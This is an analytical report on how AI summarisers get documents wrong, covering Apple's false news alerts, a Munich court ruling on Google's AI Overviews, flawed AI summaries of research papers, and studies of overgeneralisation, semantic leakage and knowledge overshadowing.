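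Apple's summary kept the sport, the player's nationality and the general nature of the news, but replaced Reis da Silva's name with Rafael Nadal's. Nadal is Spanish, so the name and nationality didn't match. The summary had the right subject but the wrong person, and correcting the name would fix most of the sentence. "Comes out" would still be slightly misleading, because Reis da Silva told the BBC that he had come out to his family, friends and coaches about five years earlier. The error was not minor for Nadal, because it made a false statement about his sexuality under the name of a trusted broadcaster.

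The source of Nadal's name is less clear. HotHardware's *Apple Intelligence Under Fire For Bungling More News Headlines, Apple Responds* states that the original story also involved him, but the BBC interview does not mention him, though it names several other players, including Billie Jean King and Martina Navratilova. Apple's model was condensing alerts, not whole articles, and the BBC's account does not quote the original alert about Reis da Silva. Nadal may have appeared in another alert in the same group, in which case the model attached his name to the news about Reis da Silva. If he did not, the name came from parametric knowledge, like the "Nigel" in Maynez and colleagues' Goldsmith example, and a famous name would have been an easy guess after the words "tennis player".

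The Littler alert had the right person and sport, but it announced his title win before the final had been played. He had won his semi-final on Thursday night, and the final was on Friday evening. A reader who knew the tournament schedule could have caught this error, while doubting the Nadal alert required some knowledge of tennis. In both messages, the false item appeared alongside accurate ones. The message naming Nadal also included a correct item about the darts, which stated that Littler would face Michael van Gerwen in the final. The message about Littler's title included items on South Korea and flu that the BBC judged accurate.

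The BBC thought that most people's summaries were probably unique, because users follow different topics and receive different alerts. That makes the error rate hard for outsiders to estimate, since newsrooms can't see the summaries that each phone makes from their alerts. Users could report problems to Apple, but Apple did not disclose how many reports it had received.

### Apple's response

The summaries appeared under the name of the app that sent the alerts. A small icon marked them as summaries, but Daring Fireball (2025), a blog about Apple, pointed out that people did not know to look for it. Even someone who had turned the feature on could reasonably assume that a false headline under the name "BBC News" was the BBC's own reporting.

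The BBC complained in December 2024 about the Mangione alert, and Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to remove the summaries of news. Apple first responded formally on Monday 6 January 2025, after the alerts about Littler and Nadal. In a statement reprinted in MacDailyNews' *Apple to clarify that its bad notification summaries are provided by Apple* (2025), Apple said the features were in beta and optional. It promised an update that would make it clearer when a text was a summary.

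A clearer label would have shown readers who was responsible for the Nadal alert, but they would still have seen its claim about him. Within two weeks, Apple went further and switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3, its iPhone software. It left them on for other kinds of app. An Apple spokesperson told Silicon Republic (2025) that the news summaries were "temporarily unavailable" and would return in a future update, after improvements. Apple gave no date, so the announcement does not show whether news summaries were available in 2026.

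### A search overview about other companies

A German case resembles the Nadal alert but involves companies instead of tennis players. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, with links to sources. Two publishing companies in Munich took Google to court because overviews had connected them with fraud. The Munich Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against Google in a judgment dated 28 May 2026, which the press reported in June.

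The judgment, LG München I (2026), lists statements that Google may no longer make. According to the overview, one of the publishers lured customers into subscriptions without their knowledge and demanded payment from people who had already paid. It supposedly often changed its name and web address to make itself hard to trace. The company publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

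The court found that the system had confused the publishers with other companies that really were dubious. The Indian Express' *Why a new court ruling against Google’s AI Overviews* adds that, according to the judges, none of the linked sources contained the connections the overview drew. When someone searched to find out whether a publisher was honest, the overview stayed on the topic of complaints about a company but attributed other companies' conduct to the publisher.

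The wording of the search may have contributed. UTS (2026), the University of Technology Sydney, reported that the false summary appeared when a user searched for the companies and accepted Google's automatic suggestion to add "scam". That word is likely to bring up pages about disreputable businesses even if the named company isn't one of them. A model that processes every retrieved page as if it were about the named company could then merge them, much as ChatGPT probably took pages about a film for evidence about Nicholas's essay. The court found that the summary mixed up different companies, but its finding doesn't establish that the added word caused this.

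The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results for themselves, and treated the overview as Google's own content. German courts had generally held search engines only indirectly liable for the pages they list. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of the written reasons, the court distinguished an overview from such a list because an overview is in its own words and contains claims found in no source. The judges also reasoned that treating overviews like ordinary results would leave the people they defame without a legal remedy. A careful reader who checked the links would have found that the pages did not support the accusation, but would have had to do the reading that the overview was supposed to save.

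Google responded that the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate and that the decision was not final. By mid-June it was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

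## AI summaries of research papers

Publishers and other companies now offer AI summaries of research papers. A paper is much longer than a group of phone alerts, and its author can compare a summary with the original line by line. Authors who have done this mostly report wrong details and missing arguments. A few summaries came closer to getting the subject wrong.

### A wrong number

In March 2025 Madison Williams-Hoffman, a doctoral student in chemistry, found AI-generated questions and answers on the web page of her first paper as lead author. The paper, in Elsevier's *Journal of Environmental Radioactivity*, examined radioactive particles that British atomic tests of the 1950s had left in the seabed around Australia's Montebello Islands. According to one answer, directly below the abstract, the study was based on three measurements. The true number was 51, as Times Higher Education's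 *AI summary ‘trashed author’s work’ and took weeks to be corrected* (2025) explains. Her team had split ten seabed samples into 50 batches and analysed an eleventh sample as a control.

According to Times Higher Education, the tool had apparently confused her methods with those of earlier research she had cited. The number may instead have come from her own paper, because the team collected its samples at three locations. An abstract rarely gives the sample sizes of other people's studies, so a mix-up with cited research would suggest that the tool had the body of the paper or had retrieved other papers. The three locations could easily appear in an abstract, so the tool could have taken the number from the abstract alone. Elsevier did not say in its reply what text the tool had received.

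The summary got only the number of samples wrong, but many readers would judge the study by that number. Williams-Hoffman said that she would "toss" a paper in her field that analysed only three samples. She needed several weeks and many messages to get the number corrected, and Elsevier later deleted the whole section without telling her. An Elsevier spokeswoman described the section as a short trial and said that the answers were clearly labelled as AI-generated and came with links for readers to verify them. Google made a similar argument in Munich. A colleague of Williams-Hoffman who studies bushfires found similar mistakes in an AI summary of one of his own papers. He reported them, but the journal's editorial department never replied.

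### Podcasts that lose the argument

Academia.edu, a commercial platform for sharing research, uses AI to turn papers into short podcasts. Bonnie Shucha, a law librarian at the University of Wisconsin, received one about her article on measuring and promoting law professors' scholarly impact, and reviewed it in WisBlawg's *Evaluating AI-Generated Podcasts of Scholarly Works*. The podcast stayed on her subject but missed most of her major themes and discussed a few scattered points instead.

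The podcast also included a promotion for the company that was not in Shucha's article. She had recommended that academics share their work on social media. The host repeated this and then suggested posting drafts on Academia.edu, calling the suggestion "a little plug". The company may have instructed the model to promote the platform, since nothing in the article would lead a model to describe its own example as a plug. Shucha also objected that the recording introduced the host as Price and never disclosed that AI had made it.

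In Thesislink's *AI Can Turn Research Papers into Podcasts*, Anaise Irvine, who edits a research-writing blog at Auckland University of Technology, describes testing Academia.edu's tool on her doctoral thesis of about 90,000 words. The thesis examined how novels and films depict genetically engineered characters as an exploited underclass. The podcast changed "Dehumanisation" to "Humanisation" and "Posthumanism" to "Postism" in the thesis title. It also changed CRISPR, a common gene-editing technology, to "CRPR", and many of its sentences made no sense. Irvine concluded that a listener would learn only that her research concerned fiction and genetic engineering.

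These errors have a pattern that Irvine doesn't discuss. Each of the three garbled terms is missing a run of letters ("De", "human" and "IS"). Whole words are missing too, as when the host asked "who gets count human" instead of "who gets to count as human". Random deletion of tokens, either while the model was writing the script or while other software was turning it into speech, would explain all of this. If that happened, the podcast is weak evidence about how well the model could identify the thesis's argument, because the errors may have been introduced afterwards.

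Both women also tried NotebookLM, a Google tool that works from documents the user supplies. Shucha found that its version of her article captured all the major themes, so the article was not unusually hard to summarise. Irvine gave NotebookLM a link to her thesis, and the resulting 23-minute discussion explained her central idea correctly and broadly followed the thesis's structure. The tool must therefore have had a good part of the text. Academia.edu already hosted the thesis on Irvine's profile, but neither she nor Shucha could tell how much of each document its tool had used.

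Irvine thought NotebookLM's one significant flaw was that it applied her argument to real people. Her thesis is a work of literary criticism about fictional clones, but NotebookLM titled its podcast "Who Owns Your Patented Body" and ended with a prediction that people might have to accept a licence agreement to receive a genetic update. Someone who heard only the title and the ending would probably think the thesis was about the ethics and ownership of biotechnology, even though the middle of the podcast described it well. Irvine thought these passages were limited and was still willing to share the recording.

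### Authors as judges

In December 2025 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, put AI summaries on the pages of articles in its Digital Library. Readers saw the AI summary first and had to select a tab to reach the authors' abstract. *If LLMs can write abstracts, what's our job?* (Nelson, 2026) is an account by a member of the library's board, which he says did not know of the change in advance. A post by Casey Fiesler, a researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, drew wide attention to the change, and other authors complained. The ACM soon made the authors' abstracts the default again, though Nelson does not recall the date. It kept the AI summaries under a clear label that gives the date the software generated them.

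Nelson writes about subtle errors that perhaps only the author would detect, but he gives no example from an ACM summary and does not mention what text the software received. The complaint he describes was partly about where the summaries appeared. A reader who saw an unlabelled summary in the abstract's usual place could mistake its errors for the authors' own, just as iPhone users could mistake Apple's false alert about Luke Littler for the BBC's reporting.

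Nelson doubts that authors are neutral judges of AI summaries of their own papers. He suggests that authors feel a kind of revulsion at a summary that competes with their abstract, so if they know a machine wrote it, they will find fault with its phrasing even if they find no real error. He also thinks people are harshest about summaries in their own field and more trusting elsewhere. As an example, he looked at AI summaries of a biology paper on the preprint site bioRxiv. The abstract was 219 words long, the summary for experts 107 and the one for general readers 88. Nelson found both summaries easier to follow than the abstract. He guessed that they were good, but he had not studied biology since high school and could not check.

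If Nelson is right, authors' complaints probably exaggerate how bad these summaries are in small matters. A summary on the wrong subject is less likely to go unreported, because the paper's author would notice immediately and have good reason to publicise it. None of the complaints about Elsevier, Academia.edu or the ACM described here involved a summary that placed a paper in an entirely different field. This is only mild evidence that such errors are uncommon in these products, since most authors never check their summaries and those who write about them are not a random sample.

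### Knowledge of the field in place of the paper

An AI summary can get a paper's field right but describe a typical paper from that field instead of the one supplied. In 2024 the IT architect Gerben Wierda tested an AI summary of a paper on Dutch pensions and argued that general knowledge of pensions had displaced the paper's own proposals, so the summary got its argument wrong. This would be harder to notice than a wrong subject, because a reader expecting a paper about pensions would still get a plausible text on that subject.

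*GenAI summaries of articles* (Bednar, 2025) records the same kind of error in more detail. Bednar, who works on information systems at the University of Portsmouth, gave ChatGPT seven articles, each as a link and as pasted text, so it should have had the full text. Most of his prompts were variations on a request for a 200-word summary focusing on the main arguments and conclusions about cybersecurity. He then searched each article for support for every factual claim in its summary, allowing for synonyms and rewording, and rechecked the article more than three times before counting a claim as an error. He lists 26 errors from the seven articles and found significant ones in every summary, though he considered much of the content reasonable.

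Seven of the 26 errors concern Kruse and colleagues' 2017 review of cybersecurity threats in healthcare. ChatGPT credited the review with findings about phishing, artificial intelligence, internet-connected devices and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. According to Bednar, the review mentions none of these. The summary got the general subject right, but a reader looking for work on the security of AI systems in hospitals would wrongly conclude that the review was relevant.

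ChatGPT also mentioned the GDPR in its summary of another of the seven articles, a 2018 work by Strielkina and colleagues on regulating connected medical devices. That article discusses HIPAA, the American law on health data, but Bednar found no reference to the GDPR in it. Writers on medical privacy often discuss the two laws together, so a model that has just written about one is likely to add the other. This fits the hypothesis of Chae and colleagues that a domain triggers its usual vocabulary. The error was easy to check because the added term was the name of a law.

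Another possible explanation for Bednar's results is that ChatGPT moved material from one article to another, if it had several in its context. Three of the seven articles have artificial intelligence or machine learning in their titles, and one of ChatGPT's sentences about Kruse and colleagues' review goes on to say what "both authors" had argued. The prompt, which told ChatGPT to focus on cybersecurity, could also have contributed. One article was an editorial introducing research on energy management, protocols and security for networks, and ChatGPT described a discussion of efficiency and cyberthreats that Bednar could not find in it. Asking for conclusions on a topic the document barely covers can lead a model to invent some. Another researcher could test both possibilities by summarising each article in a separate chat, with and without the word "cybersecurity" in the request.

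Bednar blames the basic design of generative models, whose output does not depend strictly on the source. Accurate summaries come from the same design, so it cannot explain why these particular errors occurred. One error on his list is also debatable. ChatGPT dated WannaCry, a cyberattack that hit British hospitals, to May 2017. Bednar marked this as wrong because the article refers to an attack in 2016, but May 2017 is the correct date for WannaCry. The model may have corrected a mistake in the article, much as Llama4-Scout restored the historical date of the Battle of White Mountain, or the article may have been discussing a different attack.

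Bednar also tried books. He supplied the text of two, including his own *The Socio-Technical Toolbox*, but not of three others by the systems theorist Peter Checkland and co-authors, which ChatGPT summarised anyway. Some errors were similar whether or not ChatGPT had the text. It cited pages 118 and 140 of a 108-page book by Enid Mumford, whose text it had. It also cited page 115 of a 2006 book by Checkland and Poulter, whose text it did not have, for advice on applying AI, but that page does not mention AI. It referred readers to an "Analysis One" in Bednar's own book, a term he recognised as Checkland's. Having the text did not prevent the model from attributing ideas from the wider field to a particular author. The examples cannot show whether having the text made such errors less common, because Bednar collected striking cases and did not count how many claims were correct.

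### How much of an article a tool uses

Companies rarely disclose which parts of a paper their tools process. WHSLA's *Clowning around with AI* (2025), on the blog of a Wisconsin association of health science librarians, describes a librarian's July 2025 experiment to find out. She tested the Key Takeaway feature of EndNote, a program for managing references, on an article she had published in a library journal. She used Microsoft's Copilot to generate text from a fictitious study on identifying malicious clowns hiding among the general public. She then replaced one section of her article at a time with this text and asked for a new summary.

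She replaced the title, abstract, introduction, methods, results, discussion, conclusion and references with clown text, one at a time, and EndNote's summary never mentioned clowns. She then replaced the methods, results and references together, which made 47% of the article clown text. EndNote's summary still didn't mention clowns, and neither did the overall summaries of this version from SciSpace, Perplexity and Elicit.

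The experiment gives evidence that EndNote did not rely on the abstract alone, because the version with a clown abstract did not produce a summary about clowns. The same reasoning rules out reliance on any other single section. EndNote may have used several sections and ignored whichever one did not fit, or it may have used only some of them, such as the abstract, introduction and conclusion. Those three sections were genuine in the version with 47% clown text. They normally state a paper's aim and findings, so a model could write a complete summary from them even without the rest.

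Changing a number in a paper's results section is a better test of whether an AI tool used that section than inserting absurd text, such as a mention of a clown. Suppose the results section gives a response rate of 62% and the abstract gives none. If an experimenter changes the figure to 37% and the summary reports 37%, the tool must have used the results section. A summary that omits the clown is less informative, because the model may have processed the text and left it out.

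It is partly reassuring that the summaries kept the right subject despite a large amount of text about a topic as striking as clowns. This roughly matches the odds calculation for the transformer paper, since each genuine section adds evidence for the real subject. But the summaries were still seriously misleading, because they did not reveal that the paper's methods described a hunt for malicious clowns and were therefore unusable. WHSLA warns that AI summaries can hide real flaws in methodology in the same way, but acknowledges that any short summary can miss them, including one by a person. The post describes one article and apparently one summary of each version, so it does not show how reliably the tools would ignore such text.

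### Conclusions that are too broad

Peters and Chin-Yee made the largest set of measurements in this area. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles. The sources were 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals, and 100 full medical articles. Two experts coded whether each text drew a *generalised conclusion*, such as a present-tense claim about a whole category. A third researcher coded 100 of the texts without knowing where they came from and largely agreed with their coding.

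Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many summaries of the same abstracts contained one, first when the prompt only asked for a summary and then when it also asked the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
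| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

In one such change, the original abstract reported that dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary had the correct drug, disease and age group, but it left out the doses and the duration and turned the result of one trial into a general endorsement.

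Press coverage made the differences between models sound larger than they were. Times Higher Education's *AI research summaries ‘exaggerate findings’, study warns* (2025) reported that generalised conclusions were nine times as likely in ChatGPT-4o's summaries as in the abstracts, and 39 times as likely in Llama 3.3's. Peters and Chin-Yee use similar wording, but these figures are ratios of odds. With 20 abstracts out of 100 as the starting point, nine times as many would be 180 out of 100. For ChatGPT-4o and the simple request, the raw counts give an odds ratio of

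$$\frac{65/35}{20/80} \approx 7.4$$

and the published figure of 9 comes from a statistical model that also takes account of the prompt and other conditions. The share of texts with a generalised conclusion rose from 20% to 65%, which is a little more than threefold. That is still a large change.

The request to avoid inaccuracies seems to have made the problem worse. It nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the models as a whole, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The odds of a generalised conclusion were also 76% lower at a *temperature* of 0 than at 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and a setting of 0 removes most of the randomness.

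Models that received full articles overgeneralised too. Peters and Chin-Yee compared their summaries with those medical experts had written of the same articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. The odds of generalising were almost five times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. The digest's writers know the field and write for other specialists, so summaries from a university press office might have compared less favourably with the models'.

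Peters and Chin-Yee recorded how broad each summary's conclusion was, but not whether it belonged to the right paper. If a model had summarised a trial of a different drug in careful past-tense sentences, the coders would have recorded a restricted conclusion, the better of the two outcomes. The nine randomly selected examples of overgeneralisation in the paper all stay on the subject of the original. This is consistent with gross errors being uncommon when a model has the text, but nine examples cannot rule out an error that affects one summary in a hundred. The researchers put all the models' responses online, so someone could count the summaries that get the subject wrong.

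Peters and Chin-Yee set out to measure only overgeneralisation, so their results do not establish that it is the most common error in summaries of papers. Their most recent tests date from March 2025, and companies have since replaced most of the models. The newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than the older ones, so it is unsafe to assume that later releases solved the problem.

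### Whether it was the right paper

The press team of the journal *Science* ran a test in which a wrong subject would have been easier to notice. Each week the team writes short news summaries of forthcoming papers for reporters. Eisenstadt (2025) reports in *Can ChatGPT Help Science Writers?* that in December 2023 the team set out to test whether ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, could write in the same style. She led the experiment, which ran for about a year and covered roughly 64 papers. According to NASW, an American association of science writers, this version of ChatGPT could take in new content, so the team could give it the papers.

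The writers nominated papers that they had already summarised, choosing some because they were technical or controversial. ChatGPT wrote three summaries of each: a general one, one for journalists and one that followed the team's own template. The writer who had covered the paper compared them with the human version and scored them from one to five. Eisenstadt explains in Grammar Girl's *What a ‘Science’ magazine experiment says about the future of AI* that the average scores fell between two and three. The team concluded that ChatGPT could restate a study in simpler language but did not explain its context. ChatGPT also called research "groundbreaking" so often that the team changed the prompt to forbid the word.

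In The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases*, Eisenstadt says ChatGPT presented a correlation as a cause several times. One paper had found an association between higher body mass index in childhood and the risk of schizophrenia, and ChatGPT proposed a headline stating that childhood obesity increases that risk. The headline seriously misstates the finding but gets the subject right. Eisenstadt noticed the error because she knew the study, and she doubted that she could have caught it while editing the summary without reading the whole paper. When the team asked for one summary of two papers, ChatGPT covered only one.

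Two other summaries may have gone further off the subject. Eisenstadt told Grammar Girl that one was so far off that a colleague asked her whether they had put in the right paper. Another, she said, "started talking about bacteria in the brain". She did not describe what either paper was about. A co-worker entered the material and might have supplied the wrong file for the first summary. If both summaries were on the wrong subject, and there were no others, the error affected two of 64 papers, or about 3%. The team did not count such errors, so this figure only illustrates the possible scale.

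The team's treatment of the colleague's remark may help explain why published tests report so few summaries that get the subject wrong. Eisenstadt told The Last Word on Nothing that she thought the summary must be an outlier and, to be fair to ChatGPT, decided not to make much use of it as an example. That was sensible for a test of writing style. But a summary on the wrong subject will nearly always look like an outlier or a mistake in the set-up. If evaluators remove such cases before reporting the results, the remaining errors will concern details, emphasis and style.

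The raters knew which summaries came from ChatGPT and were comparing them with their own work, so the low scores may partly reflect the bias that Nelson describes. Eisenstadt accepted this risk because only someone who had already covered a paper would notice that its summary left out the sample size or didn't say the study was in mice. Having covered the paper also helped her colleague judge whether the summary matched it. The test predates reasoning models, and as of late 2025 the team had no definite plan to repeat it with newer models.

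## Experiments in which a stray word or sentence pattern changes the answer

Most of the failures described so far are single incidents, and the people who reported them could not rerun the system with one word changed. A cue such as "bricks" may therefore have had nothing to do with the error. Researchers can test whether a cue changes the answer by giving a model two prompts that differ only in that cue. However, most such experiments use prompts of only a sentence or two, and the many other words in a full document could outweigh the cue.

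### Semantic leakage

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to continue "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it wrote "school bus driver". For a man who likes koalas, it gave "eucalyptus leaves" as his favourite food. The researchers call this *semantic leakage*, meaning that a word in the prompt influences the meaning of the output more than it would in ordinary writing.

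To measure leakage, they wrote 109 test prompts, each containing a word or phrase they call the concept, such as "koalas". Each test prompt has a control prompt that leaves the concept out. The control for the koala prompt is "His favorite food is". In a longer pair, a girl goes on a field trip to the zoo in the test prompt and just on a field trip in the control, and the model has to say what is printed on her sister's new shirt.

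The model completes both prompts, and software estimates how close each completion is in meaning to the concept. If *test* and *control* stand for the two completions, the pair scores

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{test}) > \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{control}) \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{test}) < \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{control}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if the two are equal} \end{cases}$$

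The *leak rate* is the average score over all pairs, as a percentage. If the model completes the control prompt with "pizza", the koala pair scores 1, because eucalyptus leaves are closer to koalas than pizza is. A model without leakage should score about 50%, since each completion would be closer about half the time.

Gonen and colleagues tested three GPT models and ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, at four temperatures and with three programs for comparing meanings. Every model leaked according to every program. GPT-4o's leak rates were 76.9%, 70.4% and 85.0%. The lowest rate for any model was GPT-4's 61.2%, but another program put GPT-4 at 84.4%, so the rates depend heavily on which program compares the meanings.

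A leak rate of 76.9% does not mean that 76.9% of completions leaked. Suppose that a share *f* of the pairs leak and always score 1, while the rest behave like coin tosses and average 0.5. The leak rate is then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2, which gives

$$f = 2 \times 0.769 - 1 \approx 0.54$$

or slightly more than half of the pairs.

Two English speakers who did not know the purpose of the study also judged which completion was closer to the concept. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, their judgements gave a leak rate of 66.7%, compared with 71.2% to 77.3% from the software. Part of the gap may be because the raters could answer "neither", which counts as half a point and pulls the average towards 50%. People can clearly see the effect, but the automatic figures may overstate it.

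Instruction-tuned models, which have had extra training in following requests, generally leaked more than the versions without it. This matters for summaries because chatbots use instruction-tuned models. Gonen and colleagues suspect that the extra training rewards answers with more specific content, but they did not test this.

Some of the prompts used idioms, and the literal meanings affected what the models wrote. After a woman "got cold feet" about speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she hurt her ankle the next day. After another woman gave "the green light" to a project, GPT-3.5 described an invitation's envelope as bright green. These errors resemble the one proposed in the slang explanation of Grok's vandalism story. They make it more plausible that a model could go wrong in that way, but they don't show that Grok did.

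It is less clear how much leakage should worry someone who wants a summary. A document largely determines what its summary should contain, but "His favorite food is" has no correct completion. The model has to choose something, and "koalas" is almost the only information it has. Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether such behaviour is surprising, and that it is not necessarily bad.

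Gonen and colleagues also tried longer outputs. Asked for a story about a child named Coral, GPT-4o described a seaside town, a basket for shells and a girl who knew the ocean's secrets. For a cook who wanted to use a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. Stories about 23 children with meaningful names had leak rates of 60.9% to 78.7%. But the prompts were still single sentences. The closest parallel in summarising is a request with a title and no text, such as the one that led ChatGPT to turn "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank" into an essay on grief.

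### Leakage in other models

One defence of the models is that they are building a picture of one person. If all we know about a man is that he likes yellow, a yellow bus is at least a related guess. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this by attaching the concept to someone else. In their version, Henry likes koalas and the model has to name Michael's favourite food.

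The experiment used 246 prompts with three variants each, and tested eight open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In all nine models, a concept that described one person influenced what the model wrote about another. In four of them, this influence was stronger than when the concept described the person the model was writing about.

Chen and colleagues found the same with gender stereotypes. They described a person of unstated gender who either shopped at a cosmetics store or walked past one, and asked for the person's likely gender. When the person only came near something associated with women, the share of "female" answers rose from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, coming near the thing had 73% of the effect of engaging with it.

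This result is more relevant to summaries than the one about the school bus driver. A web page has menus, advertisements and links to other stories, and a search tool may return pages about several companies at once. If a word's presence is enough to influence the output, a model could pick up a theme from the text around an article. That might have contributed to the errors in Google's overview in the Munich case. But Chen and colleagues deliberately used short prompts and left long texts to future work, because a long natural text contains many signals, which makes it hard to attribute a change to one of them. Their results also do not cover the strongest models of 2026, since Gemini 2.5 Flash dates from 2025.

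The effect of model size is unclear. Smilga (2025), in *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, ran the original 109 prompts on four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On one measure, the leak rate rose from 69% in the smallest model to 83% in the 3-billion model, then fell to 75% in the largest. On another, the 3-billion model had the lowest rate. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), which extends the idea to information a model is told to hide, cites Smilga's study as showing that larger models leak more, but Smilga's figures are too uneven to support that without qualification. In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), the leak rate in Llama models without instruction tuning fell with size, from 0.83 to 0.69 on one set of prompts and from 0.75 to 0.65 on another.

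Smilga also noticed that a model can have a low leak rate because it ignores the context, which also makes it unable to summarise the text. The smallest Qwen model, for example, continued with a tree in the yard whether the house was charcoal black or emerald green. The measure can also count a leak where nothing is wrong, such as when a text mentions a green house and the model refers back to "a green house".

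### Knowledge overshadowing

In semantic leakage, an irrelevant word has too much influence. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied what they call *knowledge overshadowing*, in which a relevant word has too little influence because the rest of the prompt suggests something more common.

The researchers began with OLMo, an open model whose training text is public. When they asked it for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Fei-Fei Li, but also a journalist and two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The words "AI scientists" had outweighed "female". In each of their five examples, the combination the model favored appeared more often in the training text than the one it neglected. In this example, the counts were 431 and zero.

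Five chosen questions can't establish that frequency was the cause, so they then set the frequencies themselves. They gave several models further training on invented facts, such as the year in which a fictitious person did research in psychology. Within each task, examples of a common type outnumbered examples of a rare type by 10, 25, 50 or 100 to 1. Afterwards they measured a relative hallucination rate:

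$$R = \frac{HR}{RR}$$

Here *RR* is the share of common questions that the model answers correctly, and *HR* is the share of rare questions to which it gives the common answer. Dividing by *RR* keeps a model from scoring well just because it never learned the common answer.

The table gives the results, in per cent, for the version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters.

| What the question tested | 10 to 1 | 25 to 1 | 50 to 1 | 100 to 1 |
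|---|---|---|---|---|
| When an event happened | 45.7 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 70.5 |
| Where an event happened | 51.2 | 59.4 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
| A person's gender | 57.8 | 60.3 | 63.2 | 68.2 |
| The word "not" | 72.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |

On every task, the error rate rose with the imbalance in the training data. Larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Since the training examples did not contradict each other, these errors came from the proportions of the data and not from false statements in it.

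A follow-up, *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), fitted a formula to the effect. The researchers trained models from scratch on random strings of tokens, so that earlier learning could not interfere. There were two types of string, and each string had a part shared by both types, a distinctive part, and an answer. In their example, "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day", the shared part is "Happy", the distinctive part is "New" or "Groundhog", and the answer is "Year" or "Day". A model that has seen the first phrase far more often may write "Happy Groundhog Year".

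Their formula has three variables:

- *P*, relative popularity, is the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones.
- *L*, relative length, is the length of the shared and distinctive parts together, divided by the length of the distinctive part.
- *S* is the size of the model.

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinctive part is the single word "singer" and the other six words are shared, so *L* = (6 + 1)/1 = 7. A model completed this sentence with Kim Jong Un. The researchers varied one quantity at a time and kept the other two constant, which gave three separate relations:

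$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

The Greek letters are slopes, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the values at which the fitted error rate is zero. Because of the logarithm, each doubling of a variable adds the same number of percentage points to the error rate, so going from 25 to 50 common examples for each rare one should raise it as much as going from 50 to 100.

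As a rough check, the two doublings in the earlier Llama 2 results added fairly even amounts on locations (8.4 and 6.6 points) but uneven amounts on dates (8.4 and 11.7). The relation also has to stop holding at some point, because the fitted line eventually passes 100%. Even so, Zhang and colleagues used the formula from random strings to predict error rates in models with further training on ordinary language, and the predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average. If the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would have been about 46% or 54%.

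They explain the error as a loss of the distinctive part. The model should predict the rare answer from the shared and distinctive words together, but its prediction slides towards the one that the shared words alone would give:

$$P(\text{rare answer} \mid \text{shared}, \text{distinctive}) \;\longrightarrow\; P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{shared})$$

In the odds calculation for the transformer paper, this would amount to leaving out the factor of 50 for "winding".

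One of their examples closely resembles a summary about the wrong document. They gave DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, the title of a paper on scaling laws and model architectures, without the paper's text, and asked who wrote it. Its answer included Kaplan, who wrote a different and much better-known paper on scaling laws. The model had answered based on the familiar phrase "scaling laws" rather than the full title.

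Another example suggests that a longer text won't necessarily correct the cue. In Schrödinger's thought experiment, a cat in a sealed box has a 50% chance of being alive. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o about a box containing a dead cat, and it correctly gave a 0% chance that the cat was alive. When they described the box at greater length, still using the word "dead", it answered 50%. The extra text raised *L* because it made the setting more familiar without making it any more obvious that the cat was dead.

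A longer document does not necessarily have this effect. If one word in 20 in the paper on electrical transformers belongs to electrical engineering, then *L* is roughly 20, however many pages the paper has. Zhang and colleagues defined *L* for a single distinctive sequence, so applying it to words scattered through a text stretches the definition. But it suggests that overshadowing explains a lost detail better than a wrong subject. Evidence about the subject usually appears throughout a document, while the fact that a study was in mice may appear once in a text that otherwise reads like a trial in people.

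### Sentence patterns as a sign of domain

A sentence pattern can act as a cue, just as a topical word can. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, frequent sequences of word classes such as adverb, verb and noun. "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" follow the same template, although the second means nothing. They report that a model answered both with "France".

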